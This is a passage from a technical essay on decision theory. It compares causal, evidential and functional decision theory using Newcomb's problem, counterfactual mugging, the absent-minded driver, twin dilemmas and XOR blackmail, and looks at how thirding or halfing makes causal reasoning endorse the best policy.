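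With two simulations, the choice depends on how the predictor treats agents who respond differently in each. Suppose an agent always takes one box and now sees a full one. If the predictor leaves the box empty for inconsistent agents, taking one box is better by $499,500. If it fills the box for them, she can take both boxes without risk, because her response to the empty box is enough to secure the money.

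The forum analysis put the probability of being simulated at 2/3 when there are two simulations. That figure includes the simulation that sees an empty box, but an agent who sees a full box can rule out being that one. For someone who always takes one box, the probability should be 1/2, which is still far more than she needs.

### Hearing that the coin landed tails

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging, with its $100 request on tails and $10,000 prize on heads. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction only after the coin has landed heads, when it needs one. It then simulates you and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails.

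If you hear "tails", either the coin landed tails and you are the real agent, or it landed heads and you are the simulation. Exactly one instance hears the word in each case, so halfers and thirders both keep their credence in heads at 1/2. The report no longer tells you how the coin landed. If you are the simulation, paying causes the predictor to give the real you $10,000, and if you are real, it costs you $100:

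> 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A CDT agent pays, and the advantage of paying is the same as in the UDT calculation from before the toss. She pays as long as her credence in being the simulation is above 1/101. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption about when the predictor runs the simulation but raises the prize to $1,000,000, so paying is better by $499,950.

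If the predictor runs the simulation before tossing the coin, there is also a simulation on tails, whose choice affects nothing. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to each of the three instances and pays, because the expected gain from paying is $3,300. A halfer gives 1/2 to being the simulation on heads and 1/4 to being the real agent on tails, and also pays, because the expected gain is $4,975.

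In the symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Someone who hears "tails" may be the simulation the predictor is running because the coin landed heads, and if she keeps her $100, the real agent loses $10,000. Keeping the money just this once can therefore have a cost even after the toss, though it had seemed to have none. Paying is again better by $4,950.

The version with the twentieth digit of π is harder because, as Soto pointed out, a simulation can check the digit and find that the predictor's report is false. The two instances then have different evidence.

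### Affecting the payout or the prediction, but not both

A CDT agent who may be the simulation and an FDT agent both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they consider different changes. With a perfect simulation, the real agent's winnings depend on what the two instances do:

| | Real agent takes one box | Real agent takes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
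| Simulation takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

The CDT agent's choice changes only one instance's act. If she is the simulation, she chooses between the rows, and the top row is better by $1,000,000 in either column. If she is the real agent, she chooses between the columns, and the right-hand one is better by $1,000 in either row. The FDT agent's choice changes both acts together, so she compares only the top left cell with the bottom right, and one-boxing is better by $999,000. Cooper and colleagues say that an agent on the simulation approach can influence either her physical choice or the prediction, but not both, whereas theories like FDT have her influence both.

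In this problem the two calculations always agree on which option is better. The CDT agent's two differences, $1,000,000 and −$1,000, add up to the FDT agent's $999,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each position, the CDT agent calculates an expected difference of half that amount.

The CDT agent doesn't need subjunctive dependence, or any account of what would follow if a function had a different output. She considers only what would happen if she took one box or both, whether she is the simulated instance or the real one. But she has to imagine the two instances acting differently even though she expects them to act alike, and Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this as they object to ordinary CDT.

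She also has a reason to treat the smoking lesion differently from Newcomb's problem. Nothing in the smoking lesion case simulates her deliberation, so she smokes, and she takes one box only where a simulation may exist. But she chooses differently from the FDT agent when the predictor uses scratch paper, and again in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Not knowing which twin she is gives her no reason to cooperate, because whichever she is, cooperating costs her $1,000 and benefits only the other. To cooperate, she would need to think that she might be a model of one twin in the other's head, and to care about the twin the model represents.

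The two approaches can also disagree when there are several simulations. Suppose that the predictor asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, and that on heads it runs two simulations and pays if both of them pay. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so the FDT agent refuses. A thirder who hears "tails" has a credence of 2/3 in being one of the simulations. If she expects the other simulation to pay, her own payment decides whether the real agent gets the $100, so paying looks better by

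> 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

She pays, and over many rounds she loses money. If she expects the other simulation to refuse, paying would achieve nothing, so she refuses too. Both policies are ratifiable for her, and the causal calculation gives her no reason to prefer the one that doesn't lose money.

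## When that credence makes causal reasoning agree with the best policy

In the mugging case with two simulations, the better policy, refusing, is ratifiable because the ex ante optimal policy is always among the ratifiable ones when everything that depends on an agent's policy is an exact copy of her. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved this general result in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, while studying forgetful decision makers in problems with no predictor.

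### The absent-minded driver

Their main example is a driver who sits in a bar planning her trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her. The second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other, so she can't plan a different action for each.

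Suppose first that she can't randomise. Always exiting gets her 0 and always continuing gets her 1, so she plans to continue. But when she reaches an intersection, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, and exiting now seems worth 2. If she had instead planned to exit, she would know that she was at the first intersection and would want to continue, so neither plan is ratifiable.

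She can do better by tossing some kind of coin at each intersection. If she continues with probability p each time, her expected payoff is

> 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. To see whether she would still endorse it on the road, consider how often she reaches each intersection. She always reaches the first, and she reaches the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of her arrivals are at the first. A thirder therefore gives probability 3/5 to being there. If she expects to follow her plan at any other intersection, her two acts are worth:

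- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

She is indifferent, so she has nothing to gain by departing from the plan. (The 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over arrivals and not over trips. A trip that gets past the first exit always ends at home or at the motel, and it contributes two arrivals.)

Halfing doesn't give this result. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a halfing rule, which divides the probability of each complete trip equally among its intersections. Under the same plan, the driver then gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting looks worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so she abandons the plan and continues. A halfer's only ratifiable policy is to continue with probability about 0.74, which is worth about 1.316 per trip, slightly less than the best plan.

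Piccione and Rubinstein call both rules reasonable and don't claim to know which is right, but they point out that the second can lead someone to accept a losing bet. Their case has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. A halfer who wakes will accept a bet that pays her $1.10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. If the researchers offer it at every waking, she loses $2 on tails and an average of 45 cents overall.

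The driver problem became known as a paradox because she can also reconsider her plan in another way. Suppose she picks a new probability of continuing when she reaches an intersection, and will use it both now and at any later intersection, while her credence of being at the first stays at 3/5. The best new probability is 1/3, so she drops the plan she made in the bar. The only plan she would keep after reconsidering it this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 per trip. This reasoning treats her choice as determining what she does later but not what she did earlier, although she would have made the earlier choice by the same reasoning.

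Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes to avoid the problem by never describing a decision so that the agent can meet two indistinguishable choices on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein credit conversations with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson with helping to shape the version in which the driver changes only her present act. They considered the matter still open, and thought that both ways of reasoning had some appeal but neither was valid in every case.

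A CDT agent changes only her present act, so the version in which the plan survives is the one that matters for her. Defenders of FDT object to imagining that her two choices differ, but doing so does no harm here, because the causal calculation supports the same plan.

### Why thirding has this effect

The driver's 3/5 is an example of a general formula for thirding. If π is the agent's policy and s is a decision point, her credence in being at s is

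> P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] ÷ Σ E[#(s′) | π]

Here #(s) is the number of times she reaches s, E is the expectation calculated before the problem starts, and the sum runs over all the decision points she can't tell apart. For the driver, this gives 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The credence depends on the policy because the policy affects how often she reaches each point.

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem is that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent who uses this formula and is able to randomise. In a 2022 paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used the same idea to find exactly which policies are ratifiable. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a policy π is ratifiable if and only if, for every action a,

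> ∂E[U | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

The derivative measures how fast ex ante expected utility rises as the agent shifts her policy slightly towards a. The condition therefore means that no small shift towards any action would help. The best policy must satisfy it, because otherwise a small shift would produce a better policy.

The driver also shows why a condition on whole policies matches a test that a CDT agent applies to single acts. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities of continuing at the first and second intersections. Her expected payoff is 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. Start with both equal to p and raise them by a small amount ε:

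- Raising p₁ alone changes the payoff by (4 − 3p)ε.
- Raising p₂ alone changes it by −3pε.
- Raising both changes it by the sum of these, minus 3ε².

When ε is very small, the last term hardly matters. The effect of changing the whole policy is then just the sum of the effects of changing one instance at a time, and a CDT agent considers one instance at a time. Thirding ensures that she weights the instances correctly. The driver reaches the second intersection only p times as often as the first, so a change there counts for p times as much in the ex ante sum, and she also gives it p times the credence. Credences have to add up to 1, so her calculation divides the total by the expected number of intersections. Continuing looks better than exiting by

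> (4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p)

This is zero only at p = 2/3. With halfing, causal reasoning no longer agrees with the best policy, because halfing gives a choice in a world with two instances only half the weight it has in the ex ante sum.

In the mugging case with two simulations, paying looked $33 better, and the same division explains why. A policy of paying with probability p has an expected value of $50p² − $50.50p. At p = 1, where the agent always pays, this value rises at a rate of $49.50 per unit of p. On average 1.5 instances hear "tails", so the gain per instance is $49.50 ÷ 1.5 = $33.

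Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proved a version of the theorem for agents who can make several observations but don't remember earlier ones. A CDT agent who uses thirding, also called the self-indication assumption (SIA), would therefore endorse whatever a UDT agent does, even though the CDT agent updates on what she sees. The theorem applies to Newcomb's problem, with opaque or transparent boxes, and to counterfactual mugging, provided the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Taylor didn't know how to extend it to problems that require being updateless about logic, such as those in which the agent simulates the predictor.

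### Other policies pass the same test

The converse of the theorem is false, because a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. Suppose the first exit is now worth 1 to the driver, the second 0 and the motel 2. Her best policy is always to continue, and that policy is ratifiable. But always exiting is ratifiable too. If she plans always to exit, she knows that she is at the first intersection. If she continued, she would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so she does better to exit now and get 1.

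A third ratifiable policy is to continue with probability 1/4. Exiting and continuing then both look worth 0.8. This policy is worth only 0.875 per trip, and no other policy is worth less. It is still ratifiable because the derivative is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the policies a causal thirder can endorse as alternatives to the ex ante optimum. It proves that these policies are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the agent's expected utility, the points that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats this as a practical advantage, because optimisation algorithms are well suited to finding such points.

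It also means the causal calculation can be badly wrong about policies far from the agent's own. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a CDT agent's estimate as a first-order approximation to ex ante utility and gives the example of a road on which every exit is worth 1. Suppose there are ten exits, missing all of them is worth nothing, and the driver plans never to exit. If she started exiting with a very small probability at each exit, her expected payoff would rise by about ten times that probability, because she would have ten chances. Extrapolating from this correctly implies that exiting more would be an improvement, but it values always exiting at 10, when no trip can be worth more than 1.

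This matters whenever several instances have to change together. In Dai's problem of the numbered copies, two copies get $10 each if they choose differently. The policy "copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B" is ratifiable, and so is the reverse. But if each copy expects the other to toss a fair coin, neither can gain by choosing A or B outright, so tossing coins is also ratifiable, though it earns each copy only $5 on average. A copy who expects coin tossing has no causal reason to switch to one of the better policies, whereas UDT1.1 would choose one of them. MacAskill's Bomb also has two ratifiable policies if the predictor uses a simulation.

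A CDT agent could list her ratifiable policies and adopt the one with the highest ex ante value. But she would then be using the ex ante ranking to choose the policy, and her causal reasoning would only confirm that she has no incentive to leave it. Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they want beliefs that justify good policies, not merely a way to find good policies. Their results, like those of Piccione and Rubinstein, show that causal reasoning permits the best policy.

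Games with more players can still have several equilibria. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with any number of forgetful players and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind, though it may not be good for any of the players.

### A 75% predictor

In some problems, thirding does lead a CDT agent to the best policy, while halfing leads it to the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2 whatever the agent would do. Its forecasts are therefore right 75% of the time. With the usual $1,000 in box A, one-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000. As with the predictor who may use an old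 questionnaire, a thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 and a halfer's is 1/4, and both take one box.

To separate the two rules, put $400,000 in box A. Cooper and colleagues don't consider this version, but its figures follow from their model by arithmetic. The ex ante values are:

- One-boxing: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000
- Two-boxing: 0.25 × $1,400,000 + 0.75 × $400,000 = $650,000

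For a CDT agent, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $400,000 if she is real. Its advantage over two-boxing is:

- With thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = about $66,667
- With halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

The thirder takes one box, which is the best policy, while the halfer takes both and averages $100,000 less per round over many rounds. As before, the thirder's figure is the ex ante difference divided by the expected number of instances, here $100,000 ÷ 1.5. Her choice therefore switches exactly where the best policy does, at $500,000 in box A. The halfer switches at about $333,333, so she gets less than she could whenever box A holds an amount between those two.

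One-boxing is the thirder's only ratifiable policy here because the agent's winnings are a sum. The simulation's choice determines what it adds to box B, the real agent's choice determines whether she also gets the contents of box A, and neither choice affects how much the other is worth. Ex ante value therefore changes at a constant rate as the agent becomes more likely to take one box, so it has no local maximum other than the best policy. Conitzer concludes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in additive problems like this one, a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante payoff, while a causal halfer sometimes does not.

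This gives causal decision theorists a practical argument for thirding, but it doesn't show that thirding is correct for everyone, because EDT has a matching result with a form of halfing.

### Dorothea and Theodora

These results all assume that anything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, but predictors and twins may depend on her policy more loosely. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can still find a self-locating credence that makes the best policy ratifiable in such cases.

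They assign each decision point in a problem to a *dependant*, a part of the world whose policy depends on the agent's. A *dependence function*, F, gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent could have. If the agent cooperates with probability p, an exact copy also cooperates with probability p, so F(p) = p. The function doesn't specify how the dependence arises, so it can represent a simulation, a forecast from notes or the similarity between twins.

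Their main example is a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other by staying silent or to defect by testifying. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides at two separate wakings, after taking a sleeping drug that prevents her from forming new memories, and one defection is enough to incriminate her sister. Dorothea's payoffs are:

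| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

> F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora's probability of cooperating, F(p), runs from 1/6 when Dorothea's probability of cooperating, p, is 0 to 5/6 when p is 1. Theodora therefore resembles Dorothea but remains somewhat indecisive even when Dorothea is certain to cooperate or certain to defect. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates twice. Her ex ante expected utility is therefore 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

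Dorothea can describe Theodora as though Theodora were simulating her, even though nobody in the story runs a simulation. At each waking, this imaginary Theodora simulates Dorothea three times. With probability 5/6 she then does what the majority of the simulations do, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. This reproduces F exactly. Three simulations at each of two wakings, plus Dorothea herself, make seven instances, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being one of the simulations.

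She then reasons causally. If she is really Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea, but only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p). Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by

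> 6/7 × 4F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

Three policies are ratifiable. The expected utilities here follow from the formula for her ex ante value:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest possible) | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest possible) | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

If Dorothea is certain she will defect, she also expects every other simulation to defect, so her vote can't change the majority. Cooperating then looks worse by 2/7, and she defects. She has the same reason to abandon a policy of always cooperating. At 0.36 and 0.88, her chance of casting a deciding vote is just large enough to offset the loss from cooperating, so she is indifferent.

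Requiring a policy to be stable rules out the worst policy but still leaves Dorothea with two, the best policy and always defecting. The worst policy is unstable because a small error in either direction leads her away from it. If she expects to cooperate with a probability slightly below 0.36, she prefers to defect, and if she expects to cooperate with a probability slightly above it, she prefers to cooperate. The best policy is stable, and so is always defecting, since she still prefers to defect when she is almost sure that she will.

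### Which kinds of dependence the method can handle

Dorothea could treat Theodora as running simulations because of the form of F. Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function if and only if the function is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities that can be written with no negative coefficients. One would expect this from a predictor who samples, because the probability of any particular set of results, such as two cooperations and a defection, is a product of the agent's probabilities, and the predictor responds to each set with a nonnegative probability.

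The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes someone who cooperates for certain if the agent's policy is an even coin toss, and defects for certain if the agent always defects. A sampler couldn't behave like this, because however many times she simulated the coin-tossing agent, every simulation might defect. She would then have to defect too, as she does when the agent always defects.

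When a problem has one simulation model, it also has others. For example, Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each waking and ignore it. Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but each simulation would be less likely to matter, and the ratifiable policies would stay the same. Cooper and colleagues prove that any two simulation models of the same problem have the same ratifiable policies. Dorothea's credence in being simulated therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the problem, which is strange if it is supposed to be a belief about where she is.

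In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a medication that has a 20% chance of confusing her so much that she chooses at random. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates at both wakings is also 0.8p + 0.1, so F(p) at each waking is the square root of that. Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is always to cooperate.

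A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces this version exactly, but a large number comes close. Theodora could run N simulations and treat the fraction that cooperate as Dorothea's probability of cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that, for any continuous dependence function, the error in this approximation shrinks to zero as N grows, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original. In Dorothea's case, once N is large enough, always cooperating is her only ratifiable policy.

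They point out a weakness in this method themselves. Many policies are the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of approximations, if the sequence is odd enough. Ex ante optimal policies differ because, in the setting they study, ratifiable policies come close to the set of optimal policies whichever sequence one uses.

They therefore also try a simulation model that only has to be accurate near the policy Dorothea expects to follow. Ratifiability is a matter of small changes, so a model that gets small changes right is enough, and such a model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable. The model can be different for each policy. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. One simulation at each of Theodora's wakings is then enough, and with one more for the medicated Dorothea, her credence in being one of Theodora's is 2/3. Cooperating gains her 1.2 if she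 is and costs her 1.6 if she isn't:

> 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = about 0.27

The last method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not use simulations. It weights each dependant by how strongly the dependant's policy responds to a small change in the agent's. The agent's credence in being at a decision point is the expected number of times that point occurs multiplied by the weight of the dependant who decides there, divided by the sum of these products over all decision points. A second function gives the effect of the agent's choice if she is that dependant. For example, choosing to cooperate makes Theodora more likely to cooperate, but not certain to.

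In the medication story, they give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea's credence in being Theodora is 4 ÷ 4.8, or 5/6. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2. Cooperating is then better by

> 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

The main theorem is that, for any differentiable dependence function, the policies ratifiable under this rule are exactly those that satisfy Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition on the derivative. These policies always include the ex ante optimal ones. A simulation model, when one is available, gives the same set.

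This method requires a credence that is harder to take literally. Dorothea gives 5/6 to being Theodora, though nobody is simulating anyone and she cares only about Dorothea's prison sentence. The method must also let her hold this credence even when she could tell the two of them apart. Cooper and colleagues note that if the twins wore shoes of different colours and Dorothea ruled out being the twin with the other shoes, CDT could no longer endorse the best policy. The weights come from the slope of the dependence function. An EDT agent who chooses between policies accounts for the dependence when she evaluates each policy, whereas a CDT agent who uses these weights accounts for it through her beliefs about who she is.

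### Where no credence is enough

The theorems rest on two further assumptions. The first is that the dependants randomise independently once their policies are set. If Theodora's policy is to toss a coin, for example, the result at one waking gives no information about the result at the other. Cooper and colleagues show that the theorems need this assumption.

The second is that the dependence function has no jumps. They prove that without it, there is a decision problem whose only ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. A theory is reasonable in their sense if it meets two conditions. An agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and must think that, if she is that copy, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. She must also give no credence to being at a decision point that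 her policy makes impossible. Her credences can depend on her policy and on the structure of the problem, but not on how much she values the outcomes.

An example shows why jumps cause trouble. Suppose a predictor can detect the agent's probability of taking one box and fills box B if that probability is at least 1/2. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent then always gets the million in box B, and half the time she also gets the $1,000 in box A, for an average of $1,000,500.

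For this policy to be ratifiable, she has to be indifferent between her two acts. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. Her credence in being the predictor's model, and what she thinks her choice would do there, must offset this gain exactly. If box A instead holds $2,000, the best policy is still to take one box with probability 1/2, so her credences must be the same as before, but the gain from taking both boxes doubles. The same credences can't offset both amounts, so any reasonable theory she uses fails to endorse the best policy in at least one of the two problems. Cooper and colleagues' theorem is stronger, because it gives a single problem in which every such theory fails.

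This difficulty doesn't arise with a smooth dependence function. Putting more money in box A would move the best policy slightly towards taking both boxes, and her credences and their effects could change along with the policy. But when the best policy is at a jump in the function, it stays there when the payoffs change.

A jump in the predictor's response doesn't always stop the best policy from being ratifiable. Nozick's predictor leaves box B empty if it forecasts any randomising, so its response jumps when the probability of one-boxing reaches 1. The best policy against it is to take one box for certain. That policy is ratifiable if the agent prefers taking one box; she doesn't have to be indifferent between her acts. A modest credence in being the predictor's model is enough to give her that preference.

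## Evidential decision theory: updating, commitment and copies

An EDT agent chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, she only needs to know how often one-boxers and two-boxers find $1,000,000 in box B. She takes one box whether the predictor simulated her, made notes on scratch paper or read her DNA at birth. She doesn't need to sign a contract, believe she might be the simulation or work out what would follow if a function had a different output. She also cooperates with her twin, even if she cares only about her own payment, because if she cooperates, that is evidence that the twin does too. An observer could in principle learn the probabilities she uses by recording how people who chose each act fared.

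The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, has also criticised how CDT handles accurate predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, raise a similar objection using a story about Death. Death foresees where an agent will be tomorrow and will meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An EDT agent expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the money. A CDT agent who expects to stay thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so she has a reason to flee, but once she expects to flee, she has a reason to stay.

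Now suppose someone offers the agent, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. If she tosses it to choose a city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. The EDT agent buys the coin because she expects certain death if she chooses without it. The CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so one of the two cities always looks at least as good to her as a toss between them. She turns the coin down, although she knows Death will find her without it.

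### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The standard objection to EDT is that it advises people not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. The agent's calculation has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, with not smoking in place of one-boxing. David Lewis called this sort of reasoning "managing the news".

The tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells (1984), is that an EDT agent who knows her own desires would smoke. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them love smoking, and the agent can notice this craving, or "tickle", before she chooses. The craving is bad news, but smoking adds nothing to it. If she has the craving, she has the lesion, and her chance of escaping cancer is 1% whether or not she smokes:

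- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
- Refrain: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

In the original problem, she doesn't know her own desires, which rules out this answer. Eells objected to that stipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent facing the problem is misled about the statistics. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation has to come from people who decide in some other way, and she has to be unaware of this.

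However, versions of the tickle defence also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she notices that she is inclined to two-box and thinks the predictor relied only on this early inclination. Her final choice then gives her no further evidence about box B, so she should take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. To smoke and still take one box, she needs a reason to think that her choice is still evidence about the prediction after she has examined her desires. She has one if the predictor is right 99% of the time even among people who notice the same inclination, because such a predictor must also foresee changes of mind.

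Yudkowsky and Soares give another case in which an EDT agent's choice depends too much on what she expects herself to do. She can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her and that she would end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, as she expected. A defender can reply that an agent who had reasoned her way to taking the $100 would know that no ray was responsible. This is again a tickle defence, and it works only if she can tell whether her choice came from her reasoning or from a ray.

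### Paying not to look

Self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent with the transparent boxes. If she saw that box B was full, she would take both boxes, so the predictor will usually have left it empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see into box B, she faces the standard Newcomb problem and expects $990,000 from taking one box, compared with $11,000 if she looks. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look, assuming the predictor foresees the blindfold. A CDT agent who is sure she isn't a simulation would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes either way.

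Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. A defender of EDT could answer that this principle assumes looking changes only what the agent knows, whereas here it also changes what she will do, and therefore what the predictor has probably forecast. But an FDT agent can look without losing anything, so the EDT agent's loss comes from how she responds to what she sees.

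Instead of covering her eyes, she could bind herself with a deposit. Before she looks, she gives $1,001 to a third party, who will return it only if she takes one box. If the predictor is perfect, her net payoffs are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the deposit | $1,000,000 | −$1 |
| Makes no deposit | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A myopic agent compares these four combinations as though she could settle both choices now. The two best combinations each pay $1,000,000, so she is indifferent to making the deposit, and even a tiny fee would make her decline it. But without the deposit, she would take both boxes once she saw that they were full. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000.

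A forward-looking agent, like McClennen's sophisticated chooser, predicts what she will do after each possible first move. If she has made the deposit, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 and loses her $1,001, so she will take one. If she has not, she will take both. This leaves only the top left and bottom right combinations, and she makes the deposit.

To reason this way, she has to treat the deposit as evidence about what is in box B. An EDT agent already treats her acts as evidence about the box in the standard problem, and the deposit is another act, so she has no reason to keep the contents fixed. Forward-looking agents usually start from the last choice and work backwards. If she kept the contents fixed while doing this, the deposit would look like a mistake, because it would reduce her payoff from $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 if the box is full and from $1,000 to nothing if it is empty.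 She can make the deposit after the forecast, provided the predictor could foresee it, whereas a CDT agent makes it only if it can still influence the forecast. Whether the deposit comes before or after the forecast, she has to know about the problem and get the chance to make the deposit before she looks.

An evidential agent who sees two full boxes will take only box B, without needing a blindfold or a deposit, if she might be the predictor's simulation and cares about what the real agent wins. Suppose the simulation is perfect. If she takes both boxes, she should conclude that the other instance does too, so the real box B is empty and the real agent gets $1,000. If she takes only box B, the real agent gets $1,000,000.

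### XOR blackmail

XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail, a problem devised by Soares and Fallenstein, doesn't require anyone to simulate the agent. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she would pay, or the house has termites and she would refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

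Who gets the letter depends on both the house and the agent's policy:

| Her policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who has received the letter pays, because she can then be sure that the house has no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she can be sure that it has them. A survey of letter recipients would support her choice, since all those who paid would have termite-free houses and all those who refused would have termites. But paying has no effect on whether a house has termites, and the survey leaves out everyone who got no letter, including people with termites who would have paid and people without them who would have refused.

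Yudkowsky and Soares say that this case is harder for EDT than the smoking lesion because the agent pays even if she knows her desires perfectly and knows she will pay. Only an agent who was already certain that she would refuse could avoid paying, since she would give paying probability zero and so could not condition on it.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, for different reasons. The CDT agent thinks that her choice can't affect whether she has termites, so paying only costs her $1,000. She believes that if she had paid, she would still have got the letter and still had termites, even though that would require a predictor error, which the problem rules out. The FDT agent believes that if she had paid, she would not have got the letter. In her calculation, a different output changes whether the letter comes but not the chance of termites.

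An EDT agent who chooses her policy before any letter arrives also refuses. Her policy is no evidence about whether the house has termites, so she gives termites the same probability under either policy. If that probability is, say, 1%, she expects to lose $10,000 by refusing and $10,990 by paying. She still uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which Yudkowsky and Soares blame for EDT's verdict because they preserve every correlation between an act and the world. She avoids the mistake because she hasn't yet learned that she is among the people who get the letter.

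### Halfing and the correlated copies

An EDT agent who updates needs a self-locating credence when several instances of her exist, and the rule that suits her is the opposite of the one that suits a CDT agent. The evidence comes partly from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee her a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004 against halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 on tails. At every waking, he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 on heads. A halfer considers each bet fair and would want it at a slightly better price. If she accepts them all, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands, because on tails she buys the second bet twice.

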